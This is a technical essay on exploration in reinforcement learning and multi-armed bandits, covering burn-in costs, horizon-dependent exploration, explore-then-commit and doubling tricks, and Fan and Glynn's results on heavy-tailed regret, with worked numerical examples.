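MVP needs about SAH⁴/ε² observed transitions to find a policy within ε of the best. Chen and colleagues note that even a learner that can sample any state and action at will, as a simulator allows, cannot improve on this order in the worst case. A simulator would still prevent bad actions from harming anyone during learning, whereas MVP has to collect its data by acting in the real environment.

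Researchers have removed the burn-in cost from online learning only for episodic problems with nonstationary transitions. The argument depends on each step having its own samples. According to Chen and colleagues, it is still unknown whether the burn-in cost can be removed when the transition probabilities are the same at every step, or when there are no episodes.

### Learning without episodes

Many tasks never restart, so a learner that makes a poor choice has to find its own way back. The standard measure of how hard this can be is the *diameter*, D, which is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from any one state to any other, using the fastest policy for each pair. Regret is T times the best long-run average reward per step, minus the learner's total reward, where T is now the number of steps.

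The best-known algorithm for this setting is UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer analysed in 2010. It keeps a set of all the MDPs that are consistent with its data and follows the best policy for the most favourable one. When the number of visits to some state and action has doubled, it computes a new policy. As *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) restates the result, with probability at least 1 − δ its regret is at most

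34 · D · S · √(A · T · ln(T/δ)).

UCRL2 doesn't need the diameter as an input, as *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) notes, but a user needs to know it to evaluate the bound.

Regret over T steps can't exceed T when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative until T reaches 34² · D²S²A · ln(T/δ). With S = 100 states, A = 10 actions, a diameter of D = 50 and δ = 0.05, that is about 9.5 trillion steps. Even with five states, two actions and a diameter of 10, it is about 125 million.

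Part of the 125-million-step figure for the tiny problem comes from rounding several terms up into the constant 34. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) lists those terms separately for a version of the bound that uses another quantity instead of the diameter. Putting the diameter back in and adding up the terms lowers the figure to about 10 million steps.

*Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) proves a tighter regret bound for a variant of UCRL2, of order √(DΓSAT), where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. No algorithm can do better than order √(DSAT) in the worst case. The diameter D is also a crude measure, because a single remote state can make it large even if a good policy never goes there. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020)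 replaces part of the dependence on D with local diameters, which can differ from state to state.

### Discounted rewards

Another way to treat a run without episodes is to discount future rewards. A reward k steps ahead counts for γᵏ of its value, with γ slightly below 1, so rewards more than a few multiples of 1/(1 − γ) steps away hardly matter. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is called the *effective horizon*.

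The optimal regret in this setting is of order √(SAT/(1 − γ)³). An earlier algorithm, UCBVI-γ, is proven to reach this order only after S³A²/(1 − γ)⁴ steps. Ji and Li (2023) made this start-up period less dependent on the number of states in *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time*. Their algorithm, Q-SlowSwitch-Adv, reaches the optimal rate after SA/(1 − γ)¹³ steps and needs much less memory.

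Noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board illustrates why the number of states matters most. The game has 3²⁵ possible positions, or about 850 billion, but lasts at most 25 moves. With 25 actions and an effective horizon of 25, the new algorithm shortens the burn-in from about 10⁴⁴ steps to about 3 × 10³¹. But for a problem with 100 states, 10 actions and an effective horizon of 50, the new algorithm has the longer burn-in, at about 10²⁵ steps against 6 × 10¹⁴. Both algorithms' burn-ins are far longer than a realistic run, even before constants and logarithms are included.

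### Why burn-in cost and lower-order terms differ

*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) distinguishes burn-in cost from lower-order terms. The burn-in cost is the time before the regret bound matches the optimal rate, while the lower-order terms are amounts of regret, made up of every term in the bound except the leading one.

Some analyses measure difficulty by the *bias span*, h, which is the largest difference in total reward that the choice of starting state can make under the best policy, instead of by the diameter. The bias span never exceeds the diameter when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the optimal regret is of order √(hSAT).

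An algorithm can have a very large burn-in cost and still have a modest bound on early regret, at least if constants and logarithms are ignored. An earlier algorithm, PMEVI-DT, which Boone and Zhang published in 2024, was the first computationally practical one to reach the optimal rate in this setting. Besides the leading term, its bound contains h · S^(5/2) · A^(3/2) · T^(9/20). Since T^(9/20) grows almost as fast as √T, the leading term overtakes this term only after h¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰ steps, which is about 10¹⁸ with two states, two actions and a span of 1. After a million steps in this small problem, however, the leading term is 2,000 and the other term about 8,000, so the bound permits an average loss of about 0.01 per step.

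Zamir and colleagues give formulas for converting between an algorithm's burn-in cost and its lower-order terms. An algorithm with burn-in cost f has lower-order terms of at most f, because it can't lose more than f in its first f steps. Conversely, lower-order terms of size f give a burn-in cost of f²/(hSA). Each conversion can lose precision.

The leading term in the regret of the FOCUS algorithm depends on how random the transitions are. In a deterministic environment this term vanishes, leaving only the lower-order terms that make up the start-up cost, so the total regret hardly grows with T.

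The size of these lower-order terms depends on whether the learner knows the span h in advance. If it does, they are of order hS²A, or 5 million for S = 100 states, A = 10 actions and h = 50. If it does not, FOCUS has terms of order h²S³A, or 25 billion in the same example. Zamir and colleagues also prove that no algorithm without prior knowledge of the span can reduce these terms below order h²SA.

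Their results also cover *γ-regret*, a measure for discounted problems that compares the learner's performance at each step with the best it could do from its current state. This measure leaves out the lasting loss from having entered a poor state, so a low γ-regret is weaker evidence that the learner avoided early damage.

### States the learner has never seen

A finite diameter means that the learner can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, argue that this condition rarely holds in practice, because designers tend to include states that can't occur. In a common taxi simulation, for example, each state combines the taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination, and 100 of the 500 combinations can't be reached from any starting position.

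UCRL2, an optimistic learner, assumes the highest possible reward in any state it has never visited and the highest chance of reaching that state that its data allow. If some states are unreachable, it keeps trying to reach them, and its regret grows linearly.

Fruit and colleagues studied *weakly communicating* MDPs, in which the learner can get from any state in one group to any other state in that group, but can't keep returning to any state outside it, whatever policy it follows. They proved that without prior knowledge, no algorithm can guarantee logarithmic regret in all such problems unless it also incurs linear regret in some of them for a time exponential in the problem's parameters.

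The proof uses a family of problems with two states, x and y. The learner starts in x, where it has two actions. The safe action earns a reward of 1/2 and stays in x. The other action earns nothing, but with probability ε it leads to y, where the learner can earn 1 at every step. If ε is above zero, the best plan is to keep trying to reach y, however long it takes. If ε is zero, y is unreachable and each attempt forgoes a reward of 1/2. The learner doesn't know ε, and a long series of failures is consistent with both ε = 0 and a very small positive ε.

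Suppose an algorithm guarantees a regret of at most 5 ln T when y is unreachable. Each attempt to reach y then adds 1/2 to the regret, so the algorithm can make at most 10 ln T attempts on average, or about 138 in a million steps. Now suppose y is reachable, with ε = 0.001. Until the algorithm reaches y, its observations are the same as if y were unreachable, so it behaves the same way. Its chance of reaching y within a million steps is therefore at most 14 percent. If it doesn't, it loses at least 1/2 per step for the entire run.

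A longer horizon hardly helps, because the permitted number of attempts grows only with the logarithm of T. In this example, the expected regret stays above T/6 for every horizon up to about 10²⁸ steps. Reaching y takes only 1,000 attempts on average, so a learner that gave up a few thousand units of reward on attempts would almost certainly find it. The length of the linear phase grows exponentially with the diameter, which is 1/ε here.

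The logarithmic regret occurs when y is unreachable, and the long linear phase occurs when y is reachable but hard to reach. By the theorem, the designer must choose which of these two problems the algorithm will handle badly.

Prior knowledge makes the choice easier. The SCAL algorithm takes an upper limit on the bias span and rejects any plan that implies a larger one. This keeps it from pursuing rewards that it wrongly assumes exist in unreachable states. But if the limit is too low, it can stop looking for a reachable state that takes a long time to find.

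Fruit and colleagues prefer an algorithm that learns within a reasonable time, even if its regret never becomes logarithmic. Their algorithm, TUCRL, rules out transitions to unseen states from any state-action pair it has tried often enough. The required number of tries grows with the square root of the elapsed time, so TUCRL occasionally allows these transitions again. Its regret is of order √T, plus a term of order D²S³A for an early phase in which regret may be linear. Here D is the diameter of the reachable part, S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. With D = 50, S = 100 and A = 10, that term is 25 billion.

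In the taxi simulation, TUCRL learned while the regret of a UCRL2-type algorithm kept growing linearly. Fruit and colleagues shrank the confidence intervals here to a hundredth of the width that the theory prescribes, so the results don't show how fast TUCRL learns when its guarantee holds. In a three-state problem, TUCRL's regret rose in sudden jumps. Each jump came from a period when the algorithm resumed its search for an unreachable state. The jumps became rarer over the run but kept recurring.

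## How the length of the run decides which early losses are accepted

Many algorithms take the horizon T as an input and use it to set how much they explore. On the same problem, such an algorithm will accept much larger early losses if its designer sets T to a million rather than a thousand.

### Exploring first and committing later

The effect is easiest to see in the explore-first strategy, also called explore-then-commit, which *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) describes as widely used in clinical trials, crowdsourcing and marketing. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) gives the example of a company that shows two website layouts equally often during a test period, then spends the rest of the month using the one that seems more profitable.

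Slivkins works out how long the test should last by adding up two losses. Suppose there are two arms with rewards between 0 and 1, and the learner tries each one N times. It plays the inferior arm N times during the test, so it loses at most N. Afterwards, it can end up with the wrong arm only if the gap is small. If both observed averages are within the confidence radius √(2 ln T / N) of the true ones, the gap of a wrongly chosen arm is at most twice that radius. The rest of the run then costs at most 2T√(2 ln T / N). Without constants and logarithms, the total is

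N + T/√N.

As N grows, the regret from the test rises and the expected regret from a wrong choice falls. The two are equal when N is T^(2/3), and the total regret is then also of order T^(2/3).

| Horizon | Exploratory rounds, T^(2/3) | Share of the run | Two arms, with the logarithm included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 381 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1% | 48,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 0.1% | 5.5 million |

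From the top row to the bottom row, the share of exploratory rounds falls by a factor of 100, while their number rises by a factor of 10,000. If each round is a patient, the average loss falls even though far more people receive a treatment chosen without regard to results.

The schedule is also wasteful because it has to suit every possible gap. In a run of a million rounds, long tests are useful for small gaps of around 0.01. Losses during the test are largest when the gap is 1. A handful of trials would reveal such a gap, but explore-first would still give 24,000 patients a treatment that never works.

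### Why stopping rules depend on T

A learner that watches its results can stop exploring sooner, but the evidence it needs still depends on T. If it commits to the wrong arm, it can lose up to 1 in every remaining round, or up to T in total. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey of problems in which the learner compares arms in pairs, describes the usual solution, which is to explore until the probability of error is at most 1/T. The expected loss from a wrong commitment is then at most 1/T × T = 1. A longer run therefore requires stronger evidence, and so more early trials.

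Garivier and colleagues (2016) calculated the regret of this approach for two Gaussian arms of variance 1. For long runs, the lowest achievable regret is a multiple of ln T / Δ that depends on the strategy.

| Strategy | Learner knows the gap | Learner doesn't know the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Try each arm a fixed number of times, then commit | 4 | no logarithmic rate possible |
| Explore until the evidence is strong enough, then commit | 1 | 4 |
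| Never commit | 1/2 | 2 |

Committing doubles the regret because the learner can't go back if later results are disappointing.

The horizon matters much less when the learner knows the gap. For a gap of 0.1, their formula for the fixed test gives about 2,280 trials of each arm in a run of a million rounds and about 4,890 in a run of a billion. The number of trials roughly doubles, whereas T^(2/3) grows a hundredfold. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet, 2013) shows that a learner can keep its total regret below a constant, however long the run, if it knows the best arm's average reward and a positive lower limit on the smallest gap.

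### When a costly trial pays

In these examples, no single trial causes a loss of more than 1. Suppose a learner has a familiar action and an untested one. The untested action either earns g more than the familiar one in every round or causes a loss of L, and the learner finds out which after one trial. If it causes the loss, the learner returns to the familiar action.

If the learner never tries the action, its regret is gT when the action is good and zero when it is bad. If it tries the action immediately, its regret is zero when the action is good and L when it is bad. A learner that wants the smallest worst-case regret compares gT with L and tries the action when

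gT > L.

The probability p that the action is good doesn't appear in this condition. A learner that maximises expected reward does take it into account, and tries the action when

pgT > (1 − p)L.

With g = 0.01, L = 1,000,000 and p = 0.01, the worst-case learner tries the action once the horizon exceeds 100 million rounds, while the expected-reward learner tries it only once the horizon exceeds 9.9 billion.

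| Horizon | Total gain if the action is good | Smallest worst-case regret | Highest expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | don't try | don't try |
| 1 billion | 10 million | try | don't try |
| 10 billion | 100 million | try | try |

In a run of a billion rounds, the trial lowers expected total reward by 890,000, but the worst-case learner still makes it. In a run of 10 billion rounds, both learners make the trial, although it still has a 99 percent chance of losing a million in reward.

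A learner that can choose at random minimises its worst expected regret by trying the action with probability gT/(gT + L). This probability rises gradually with the length of the run. It is 50 percent at 100 million rounds and 99 percent at 9.9 billion, so in a long enough run the learner is still almost certain to try the action.

An algorithm that guarantees sublinear regret whether the action is good or bad must eventually try it. If the action is good, expected regret is at least gT times the probability that the learner never tries it, so that probability must go to zero as T grows. The learner behaves the same way in both cases until it tries the action, so if the action is bad, the learner will almost certainly suffer the loss in a long enough run.

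That loss hardly affects the average over a long run. A loss of a million amounts to 0.01 per round over 100 million rounds, and to 0.000001 per round over a trillion. The same is true of any finite one-off loss. If L is a thousand times larger, both thresholds are a thousand times longer, but the learner still tries the action if the run is long enough.

### Known horizons, anytime algorithms and doubling

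If the learner knows the horizon T, it has a reason to explore early, because a discovery is only useful in the rounds that remain. If T is 10 billion rounds, the expected-reward learner should try the untested action at once. After the first 100 million rounds, the trial is no longer worth the risk.

Besson and Kaufmann (2018) point out in *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits* that researchers often fix the number of patients in a clinical study in advance, but that nobody knows how many people will visit a website. An algorithm that doesn't need to know the length of the run, T, in advance is called *anytime*.

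If T is unknown, the designer can use an upper limit instead, as Slivkins suggests for algorithms whose exploration grows only with the logarithm of T. If a run lasts a million rounds but the designer enters a billion, the limit on UCB1's trials of each inferior arm rises by only half. But explore-first would schedule a million exploratory rounds, so the run would end before any result had influenced a choice.

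Anytime algorithms instead spread exploration over the whole run. One version of epsilon-greedy explores at round t with probability about t^(−1/3), which is 10 percent at round 1,000 and 1 percent at round one million. Its total exploration is of the same order as in explore-first, and the T^(2/3) bound holds at every round. The original UCB1 explores much less but also never stops. A doctor using it to choose between treatments that cure 60 and 30 percent of patients gives the worse one to about 15 more people each time the number of patients doubles, if the observed cure rates match the true ones.

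The *doubling trick* turns an algorithm that needs T into one that doesn't. The designer starts with a short horizon and, each time it runs out, restarts the algorithm with one twice as long. Besson and Kaufmann calculated how much this adds to the regret bound. A √T bound becomes at most about 3.4 times larger, and their formula gives a factor of about 2.7 for a T^(2/3) bound. A logarithmic bound no longer holds, because a run of T rounds has about log₂ T restarts and each adds logarithmic regret, which makes the total at least of order (ln T)².

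Restarting also repeats the heavy exploration. Under explore-first with doubling, a phase of 524,288 rounds begins after about as many rounds have already passed. The learner discards everything it has learned and explores for roughly the next 6,500 rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Slivkins calls this forgetting "not very practical". Newer algorithms can have the same problem. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025) applies doubling to arms that get better with use, and uses half of every phase to estimate how good the best arm is.

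Besson and Kaufmann prove that fewer restarts preserve a logarithmic bound when each horizon is the square of the one before, such as 256, 65,536 and 4.3 billion. But this schedule works poorly with explore-first. After round 65,536, the algorithm would prepare for 4.3 billion rounds by exploring for about 2.6 million. If the run ended at round one million, the last 934,000 rounds would all have been exploration.

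### When the best action depends on T

When an arm improves with use, the best arm can depend on how long the run lasts, unlike in an ordinary bandit problem. Amichay and Mansour (2025), in *Rising Rested MAB with Linear Drift*, study arms whose average reward rises by a fixed amount with each use. They prove that if the learner doesn't know the run's length, T, its regret can be linear.

The proof uses two arms. One always gives a reward of 1. The other's reward starts very small and grows with each use, for example 0.001 on the first use, 0.002 on the second and so on. Over 1,000 rounds, the total reward is 1,000 from the steady arm and about 500 from the improving arm. Over 3,000 rounds, the totals are 3,000 and about 4,500.

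If a learner uses the steady arm for fewer than half of the first 1,000 rounds and the run stops there, it earns at most about 625, when it could have earned 1,000. If it uses the steady arm for more than half of those rounds and the run continues to round 3,000, it can earn at most about 3,625 out of a possible 4,500. Either way, it loses a fixed fraction of the available reward. This is true even for a learner that knows exactly how both arms behave, because it doesn't know the length of the run, T.

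Amichay and Mansour show that when T is known, a version of explore-then-commit achieves the best possible regret rate, up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed number of arms, that rate is T^(4/5), which is about 63,000 for a million rounds, compared with 10,000 for T^(2/3). Exploration loses more reward here because the best arm's reward is highest in its final uses, and every round spent on another arm removes one of them.

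Partial knowledge of T may be enough for a learner. *Towards Minimax Online Learning with Unknown Time Horizon* (2013) considers games of random length against an adversary. In one such game, a learner that knows the probability of each length can do as well as if it knew T, as long as the adversary doesn't know T either. According to the paper, however, the learner probably won't know these probabilities in practice.

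### Short horizons and discounting

On a short run, exploration may not be worthwhile. In the example with the untested action, neither learner should try it if only a million rounds remain. Having too many options causes a similar problem. UCB1 starts by trying every arm once, so a doctor using it with 1,000 patients and 2,000 possible treatments would never use the same treatment twice. *On Regret with Multiple Best Arms* (2020) observes that many modern applications have more actions than rounds, and argues that the horizon and the arms together determine how hard a problem is.

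Settling for a good arm can then be better than looking for the best one. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) illustrates this with unlimited arms whose fixed rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A single trial reveals an arm's reward exactly. Thompson sampling never repeats an arm, because a better one always exists, so it loses 0.5 per round on average.

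Their alternative stops searching at the first arm whose reward is at least 1 − ε. The search takes about 1/ε trials and loses about 1/(2ε) in total, and from then on the learner loses about ε/2 per round. If each round counts for α times as much as the one before, the best ε is about √(1 − α), so the learner should be more selective when the future counts for more. With α = 0.99, it should accept any arm with a reward of at least 0.9. With α = 0.9999, the threshold rises to 0.99, and total discounted regret is at most about 100, compared with 5,000 for Thompson sampling.

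Discounting therefore works like a shorter horizon. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent's effective horizon as the number of steps after which the remaining rewards have at most a chosen small fraction of the total weight. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a fraction of 1 percent, this is 459 steps. The simpler measure used for MDPs, 1/(1 − γ), gives 100.

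In the break-even calculation, 1/(1 − γ) replaces T, because a gain of g in every future round is worth about g/(1 − γ) today. If 1/(1 − γ) is a million, the untested action can gain at most about 10,000, so the learner rejects it. The calculation is the same in every later round, so the learner never tries the action, even if the run lasts forever. It avoids the loss of a million, but if the action is good, the learner's undiscounted regret grows linearly.

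The same formula applies when the length of the run is uncertain and the run continues after each round with probability γ. Its expected length is then 1/(1 − γ), and a learner that maximises expected total reward should act as if it were discounting by γ.

### Who decides T

Theorems treat T as given, but in practice someone has to choose it, which can be hard even when the number of participants is fixed. A doctor running a drug trial could count only the patients in the study, or also everyone who will later receive the winning drug.

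Suppose a million people will receive one of two drugs, which cure 60 and 55 percent of patients. A designer who sets T to 1,000 and follows the T^(2/3) rule first tests the drugs on 100 other people, 50 on each drug. The worse drug has about a 31 percent chance of looking better, so the expected loss is around 15,000 cures. A designer who sets T to a million tests the drugs on 10,000 people. That test loses about 250 cures, but it almost certainly identifies the better drug.

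The best argument for a long horizon is a trial like this one, where many people benefit later and each patient on the worse drug loses only 5 percentage points of their chance of a cure. One patient's bad result also doesn't make the next patient's treatment worse. But the harm falls on people in the trial while others get most of the benefit, so choosing the horizon T also means deciding how much the first patients should give up for later ones.

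The argument is much weaker for the untested action that may lose a million. The expected gain from trying it depends on billions of later rounds taking place. If the loss could end the run or permanently reduce later rewards, those rounds may not make up for it, and increasing T in the formula doesn't help.

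## Unlucky starts and the spread of regret across runs

Most regret bounds limit the average over many possible runs, but someone who deploys a learner once gets a single run, and the regret in that run can be hundreds of times the average. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) proved that the algorithms with the lowest possible average regret in long runs all carry this risk. For many kinds of reward, the probability of a large regret falls only in inverse proportion to its size. Large regret usually results from bad luck in the best arm's first few trials.

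The regret of a single run, Σₐ Δₐ Nₐ(T), varies between runs because the learner's choices depend on the rewards it happens to see. It excludes the direct effect of luck on the rewards received, which no algorithm can control.

### A tail of one in x

One of Fan and Glynn's test problems has two arms with Gaussian rewards of variance 1 and means of 0.1 and 0. Over a million rounds, an algorithm that attains the Lai–Robbins rate plays the inferior arm about 2,763 times on average, for a regret of about 276 out of a possible 100,000.

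In most long runs, regret stays fairly close to the average. Fan and Glynn cite a central limit theorem from their other work, and for this problem it gives a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 105. If that curve also described rare runs, regret would exceed 1,000 in about three runs in a trillion.

Their main theorem gives a very different answer. The probability that the algorithm plays the second-best arm more than x times is

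P(N > x) ≈ 1/x

for every x from any small fixed power of T up to nearly T itself. A regret above 1,000 means more than 10,000 plays of the inferior arm, so its probability is around 1 in 10,000. The symbol ≈ means equality on a logarithmic scale: ln P divided by ln x tends to −1 as T grows. The theorem therefore fixes the power of x but no constant factor, and a probability of 5/x or 1/(5x) would also satisfy it.

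The tail can't be heavier than this because, by Markov's inequality, the probability of more than x plays is at most the average number of plays divided by x, and that average grows only with ln T. Fan and Glynn show that the tail is also no lighter.

The theorem applies to algorithms that attain the Lai–Robbins rate, including its constant, on every problem in a class. Fan and Glynn call these algorithms *optimized*. Examples are Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, a variant of UCB1 with confidence limits based on KL divergence. The rewards must come from a one-parameter exponential family that the algorithm's designer has correctly identified, such as Gaussian distributions with a known variance. The family must also satisfy *discrimination equivalence*, a condition on how hard it is to tell its members apart.

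### Why a bad start lasts

Like UCB1, KL-UCB first plays each arm once and then adds a confidence radius to each observed average. For Gaussian rewards with variance 1, the radius at round t is about √(2 ln t / n) for an arm with n plays. If the better arm's first reward is very low, the algorithm switches to the other arm and returns only when the better arm's radius has grown enough to offset that reward. The table shows how long that takes if the other arm's observed average equals its true average of 0.

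| First reward from the better arm | Chance of a reward this low or lower | Algorithm returns at about round |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 in 1,000 | 190 |
| −4 | 1 in 48,000 | 3,900 |
| −5 | 1 in 5.9 million | 280,000 |

The chance that an arm's first reward is −r or lower shrinks roughly like e^(−r²/2). With only one trial, the arm's confidence radius doesn't reach r until about round e^(r²/2). The delay therefore grows about as fast as its probability falls, so the chance of a delay longer than x rounds shrinks roughly like 1/x.

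Correction is slow because the algorithm learns nothing about an arm while it isn't playing it. Only the growth of ln t makes the algorithm try the arm again, but recovery is quick after that. After a first reward of −5 and a second of 0.1, the arm's average is −2.45, but its radius is about 3.5, so the algorithm plays it again.

Several poor rewards in a row can have the same effect as a single terrible one. Fan and Glynn explain that on the order of ln T unusually low rewards are enough to make the learner neglect the best arm for most of the run. The probability of such a streak falls exponentially with its length, so a streak this long has a probability that is a power of 1/T. Overrating the inferior arm for most of the run is far less likely, because the learner would keep playing that arm and would need on the order of T unusually high rewards to keep overrating it. Fan and Glynn prove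 that in runs with large regret, the observed averages of the inferior arms are almost always close to their true values.

### The change-of-measure argument

To prove the lower bound on the tail, Fan and Glynn compare two problems that differ in one arm, as Garivier and colleagues did for the initial linear phase. In the original problem, the first arm is the best, with mean μ₁, and the second has mean μ₂. In the altered problem, the first arm's mean is m, which is below μ₂. An optimized algorithm has to perform well there too, so it plays the second arm in nearly every round and the first only about ln T / KL(m, μ₂) times, where KL(m, μ₂) is the KL divergence between the reward distributions with means m and μ₂.

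In the original problem, the first arm can by chance produce rewards that look as if its average were m. Each additional play makes this less likely by a factor of about e^(−KL(m, μ₁)). Over the number of plays just given, the probability comes to about

T^(−KL(m, μ₁) / KL(m, μ₂)).

The algorithm's choices depend only on the rewards, so it behaves as it would in the altered problem and plays the inferior arm nearly all the time.

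The proof can use any m below μ₂, and the best choice makes the exponent smallest in magnitude. In the Gaussian example, m = −0.1 requires about 2,763 slightly poor rewards and gives a probability of T⁻⁴. With m = −1, about 28 worse rewards are enough, and the probability is T^(−1.21). As m falls further, the exponent approaches −1. Large regret is therefore much more likely to come from a few very poor rewards than from thousands of slightly poor ones.

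Fan and Glynn also use this argument to give a new proof of the Lai–Robbins bound. If an algorithm explored even less, it would abandon the first arm after fewer poor rewards. On some problems, the tail of its regret distribution would then be heavier than 1/x, and its average regret would grow as a power of T.

### Which rewards produce the heaviest tail

Discrimination equivalence means that the ratio of the two divergences can be made arbitrarily close to 1. It holds for Gaussian rewards with known variance, and for families with a lowest possible reward if that exact value has zero probability.

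Yes-or-no rewards don't meet the condition, because the worst possible luck is an unbroken series of failures, and a better arm is less likely to produce one. Fan and Glynn show that KL-UCB's exponent for these rewards is −ln(1 − p₁)/ln(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the best and second-best success rates. With treatments that cure 60 and 55 percent of patients, the exponent is about −1.15. It approaches −1 as the gap narrows, so some problems in every such family have a tail close to 1/x.

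With more than two arms, the probability that KL-UCB plays the third-best arm more than x times falls at least as fast as 1/x², because this happens only if both better arms start badly. The tail of the regret distribution therefore depends on the two best arms, although every inferior arm adds to the average regret.

Real rewards often don't fit a simple family of distributions. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extended an algorithm called KL_inf-UCB to much broader classes, including all distributions on a known interval and all distributions with a known bound on one moment. They proved that the algorithm attains the Lai–Robbins rate on these classes, and that its tail for the second-best arm is no heavier than 1/x. Markov's inequality already gives this bound on the tail for losses that grow as a power of T.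 Their result extends it to smaller losses, down to slightly above ln T, and proves lighter tails for the third-best arm and below.

Neither of those two classes is discrimination equivalent, so the true tail could be lighter than 1/x. Panda and Agrawal don't determine how much lighter, but they find the exact exponent when rewards are limited to a known, finite set of values, such as star ratings.

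### A million deployments

Suppose a company runs the same optimized algorithm in a million independent deployments, each with a million rounds and the two Gaussian arms. Treating 1/x as exact gives the counts below, though the true counts could be several times higher or lower.

| Plays of the inferior arm | Regret | Deployments out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | More than 1,000 | 100 |
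| More than 100,000 | More than 10,000 | 10 |
| More than 500,000 | More than 50,000 | 2 |

These cases barely change the average. With a tail of 1/x, deployments with between 10,000 and 100,000 plays of the inferior arm add only about two plays to an overall average of 2,763. A company that monitored only average regret would probably miss them. If the deployments shared their early data, a single streak of poor rewards could affect all of them.

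Rare runs with very large regret strongly affect measures that give extra weight to large losses. Fan and Glynn prove that, under the conditions of their theorem, the mean of regret^p for p > 1 grows at least roughly as fast as T^(p−1). Mean squared regret (p = 2) therefore grows at least roughly in proportion to T, even though mean regret grows only with ln T. Over a trillion rounds of the Gaussian problem, the spread of regret across typical runs is about 150 according to the central limit theorem, but a few disastrous runs raise the true standard deviation to the order of 100,000.

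### When the assumptions about rewards are slightly wrong

At an exponent of −1, average regret is still logarithmic, but it grows as a power of T if large losses are even slightly more likely than the theory assumes.

This happens when the designer underestimates the variance. Fan and Glynn show that if KL-UCB assumes Gaussian rewards with variance σ² but the true variance is σ₀², the tail exponent is −σ²/σ₀². When σ₀² is larger than σ², average regret grows at least roughly as T^(1 − σ²/σ₀²), and the same result holds for Thompson sampling. Regret therefore grows at least about as fast as √T if the true variance is twice the assumed variance, and T^(3/4) if it is four times as large. The rate approaches T as the ratio increases. In the earlier example, a first reward of −5 or lower has a chance of 1 in 5.9 million if the variance is 1, but about 1 in 190 if it is 4.

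Correlation between successive rewards has a similar effect, because poor rewards then come in streaks. Fan and Glynn study arms where each reward depends partly on the previous one, with correlation β between them. An arm's reward sequence advances only when the learner plays that arm. Even if the algorithm uses the correct variance, the tail exponent is at least −(1 − β)/(1 + β). When β = 0.5, this bound is −1/3, so average regret grows at least about as fast as T^(2/3).

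The same problem can occur with yes-or-no rewards. In one example, the best arm succeeds 80 percent of the time and the next best 70 percent. KL-UCB's exponent is −1.34 if successive results are independent. It rises to −0.58 if the best arm succeeds 87.5 percent of the time after a success but only 50 percent after a failure, even though the arm's long-run success rate is still 80 percent. Such streaks are plausible in practice, for instance when one cause makes several neighbouring trials fail.

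Fan and Glynn tested these predictions in simulations with two arms. On the Gaussian problem, they estimated how often KL-UCB played the inferior arm in at least 80 percent of rounds. With an assumed variance of 1 and true variances σ₀² between 1 and 4, the estimated exponents approached −1/σ₀². For rewards with correlations between 0 and 0.9, the exponents roughly approached the predicted limit, which suggests that the lower bound for correlated rewards is exact. For yes-or-no rewards with success rates of 50 and 40 percent, the predicted exponent of −1.36 fitted runs of only 5,000 rounds. The theorems cover only the limit of long runs, so this fit is evidence that the heavy tail also appears in short ones.

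### The remedy and its price

Fan and Glynn propose multiplying the logarithm in KL-UCB's confidence limit by 1 + b, where the user chooses b. For Gaussian rewards, this widens the radius by a factor of √(1 + b). The tail exponent becomes −(1 + b) or lower, so with b = 1 the probability of playing the inferior arm more than 500,000 times falls from about 1 in 500,000 to about 1 in 250 billion. After a first reward of −5, the algorithm returns to the better arm at about round 820 instead of round 280,000.

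In exchange, the algorithm explores every inferior arm 1 + b times as much in the long run. Fan and Glynn prove that any algorithm achieving the lighter tail on every problem in a class must play each inferior arm at least 1 + b times as often as the Lai–Robbins bound requires. In simulations of 7,000 rounds with b between 0 and 0.75, the tail exponents agreed with the prediction.

If the reward model is correct and the user cares only about average regret, the change isn't worth making. With b = 1, average regret in the Gaussian example rises by about 276 per deployment, while all the runs with more than 10,000 plays of the inferior arm together contribute less than 1 to it. The extra exploration makes sense for a user who considers one loss of 50,000 worse than 50,000 losses of 1.

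Extra exploration also makes sense for a user who doubts the model. A given b keeps average regret logarithmic as long as the true variance is at most 1 + b times the assumed one. If the true variance is four times the assumed one, ordinary KL-UCB has an average regret on the order of 3,000 in a million rounds, while the long-run formula for b = 3 gives at most about 1,100. Fan and Glynn give no such guarantee for correlated Gaussian rewards, but in simulations of 10,000 rounds with correlations up to 0.45, extra exploration lightened the tail as intended. At the highest correlation, this took 2.9 times the usual amount of exploration.

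### Trading average regret for a lighter tail

Even with a large b, the probability of a disastrous run falls only as a power of 1/T. In *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022) studied when it can fall exponentially. They call a tail *light* if the probability of losing a constant fraction of T is at most about e^(−T^c) for some positive c. They proved that no algorithm has a light tail if its regret on every fixed problem grows more slowly than every positive power of T, so no algorithm with logarithmic regret has one.

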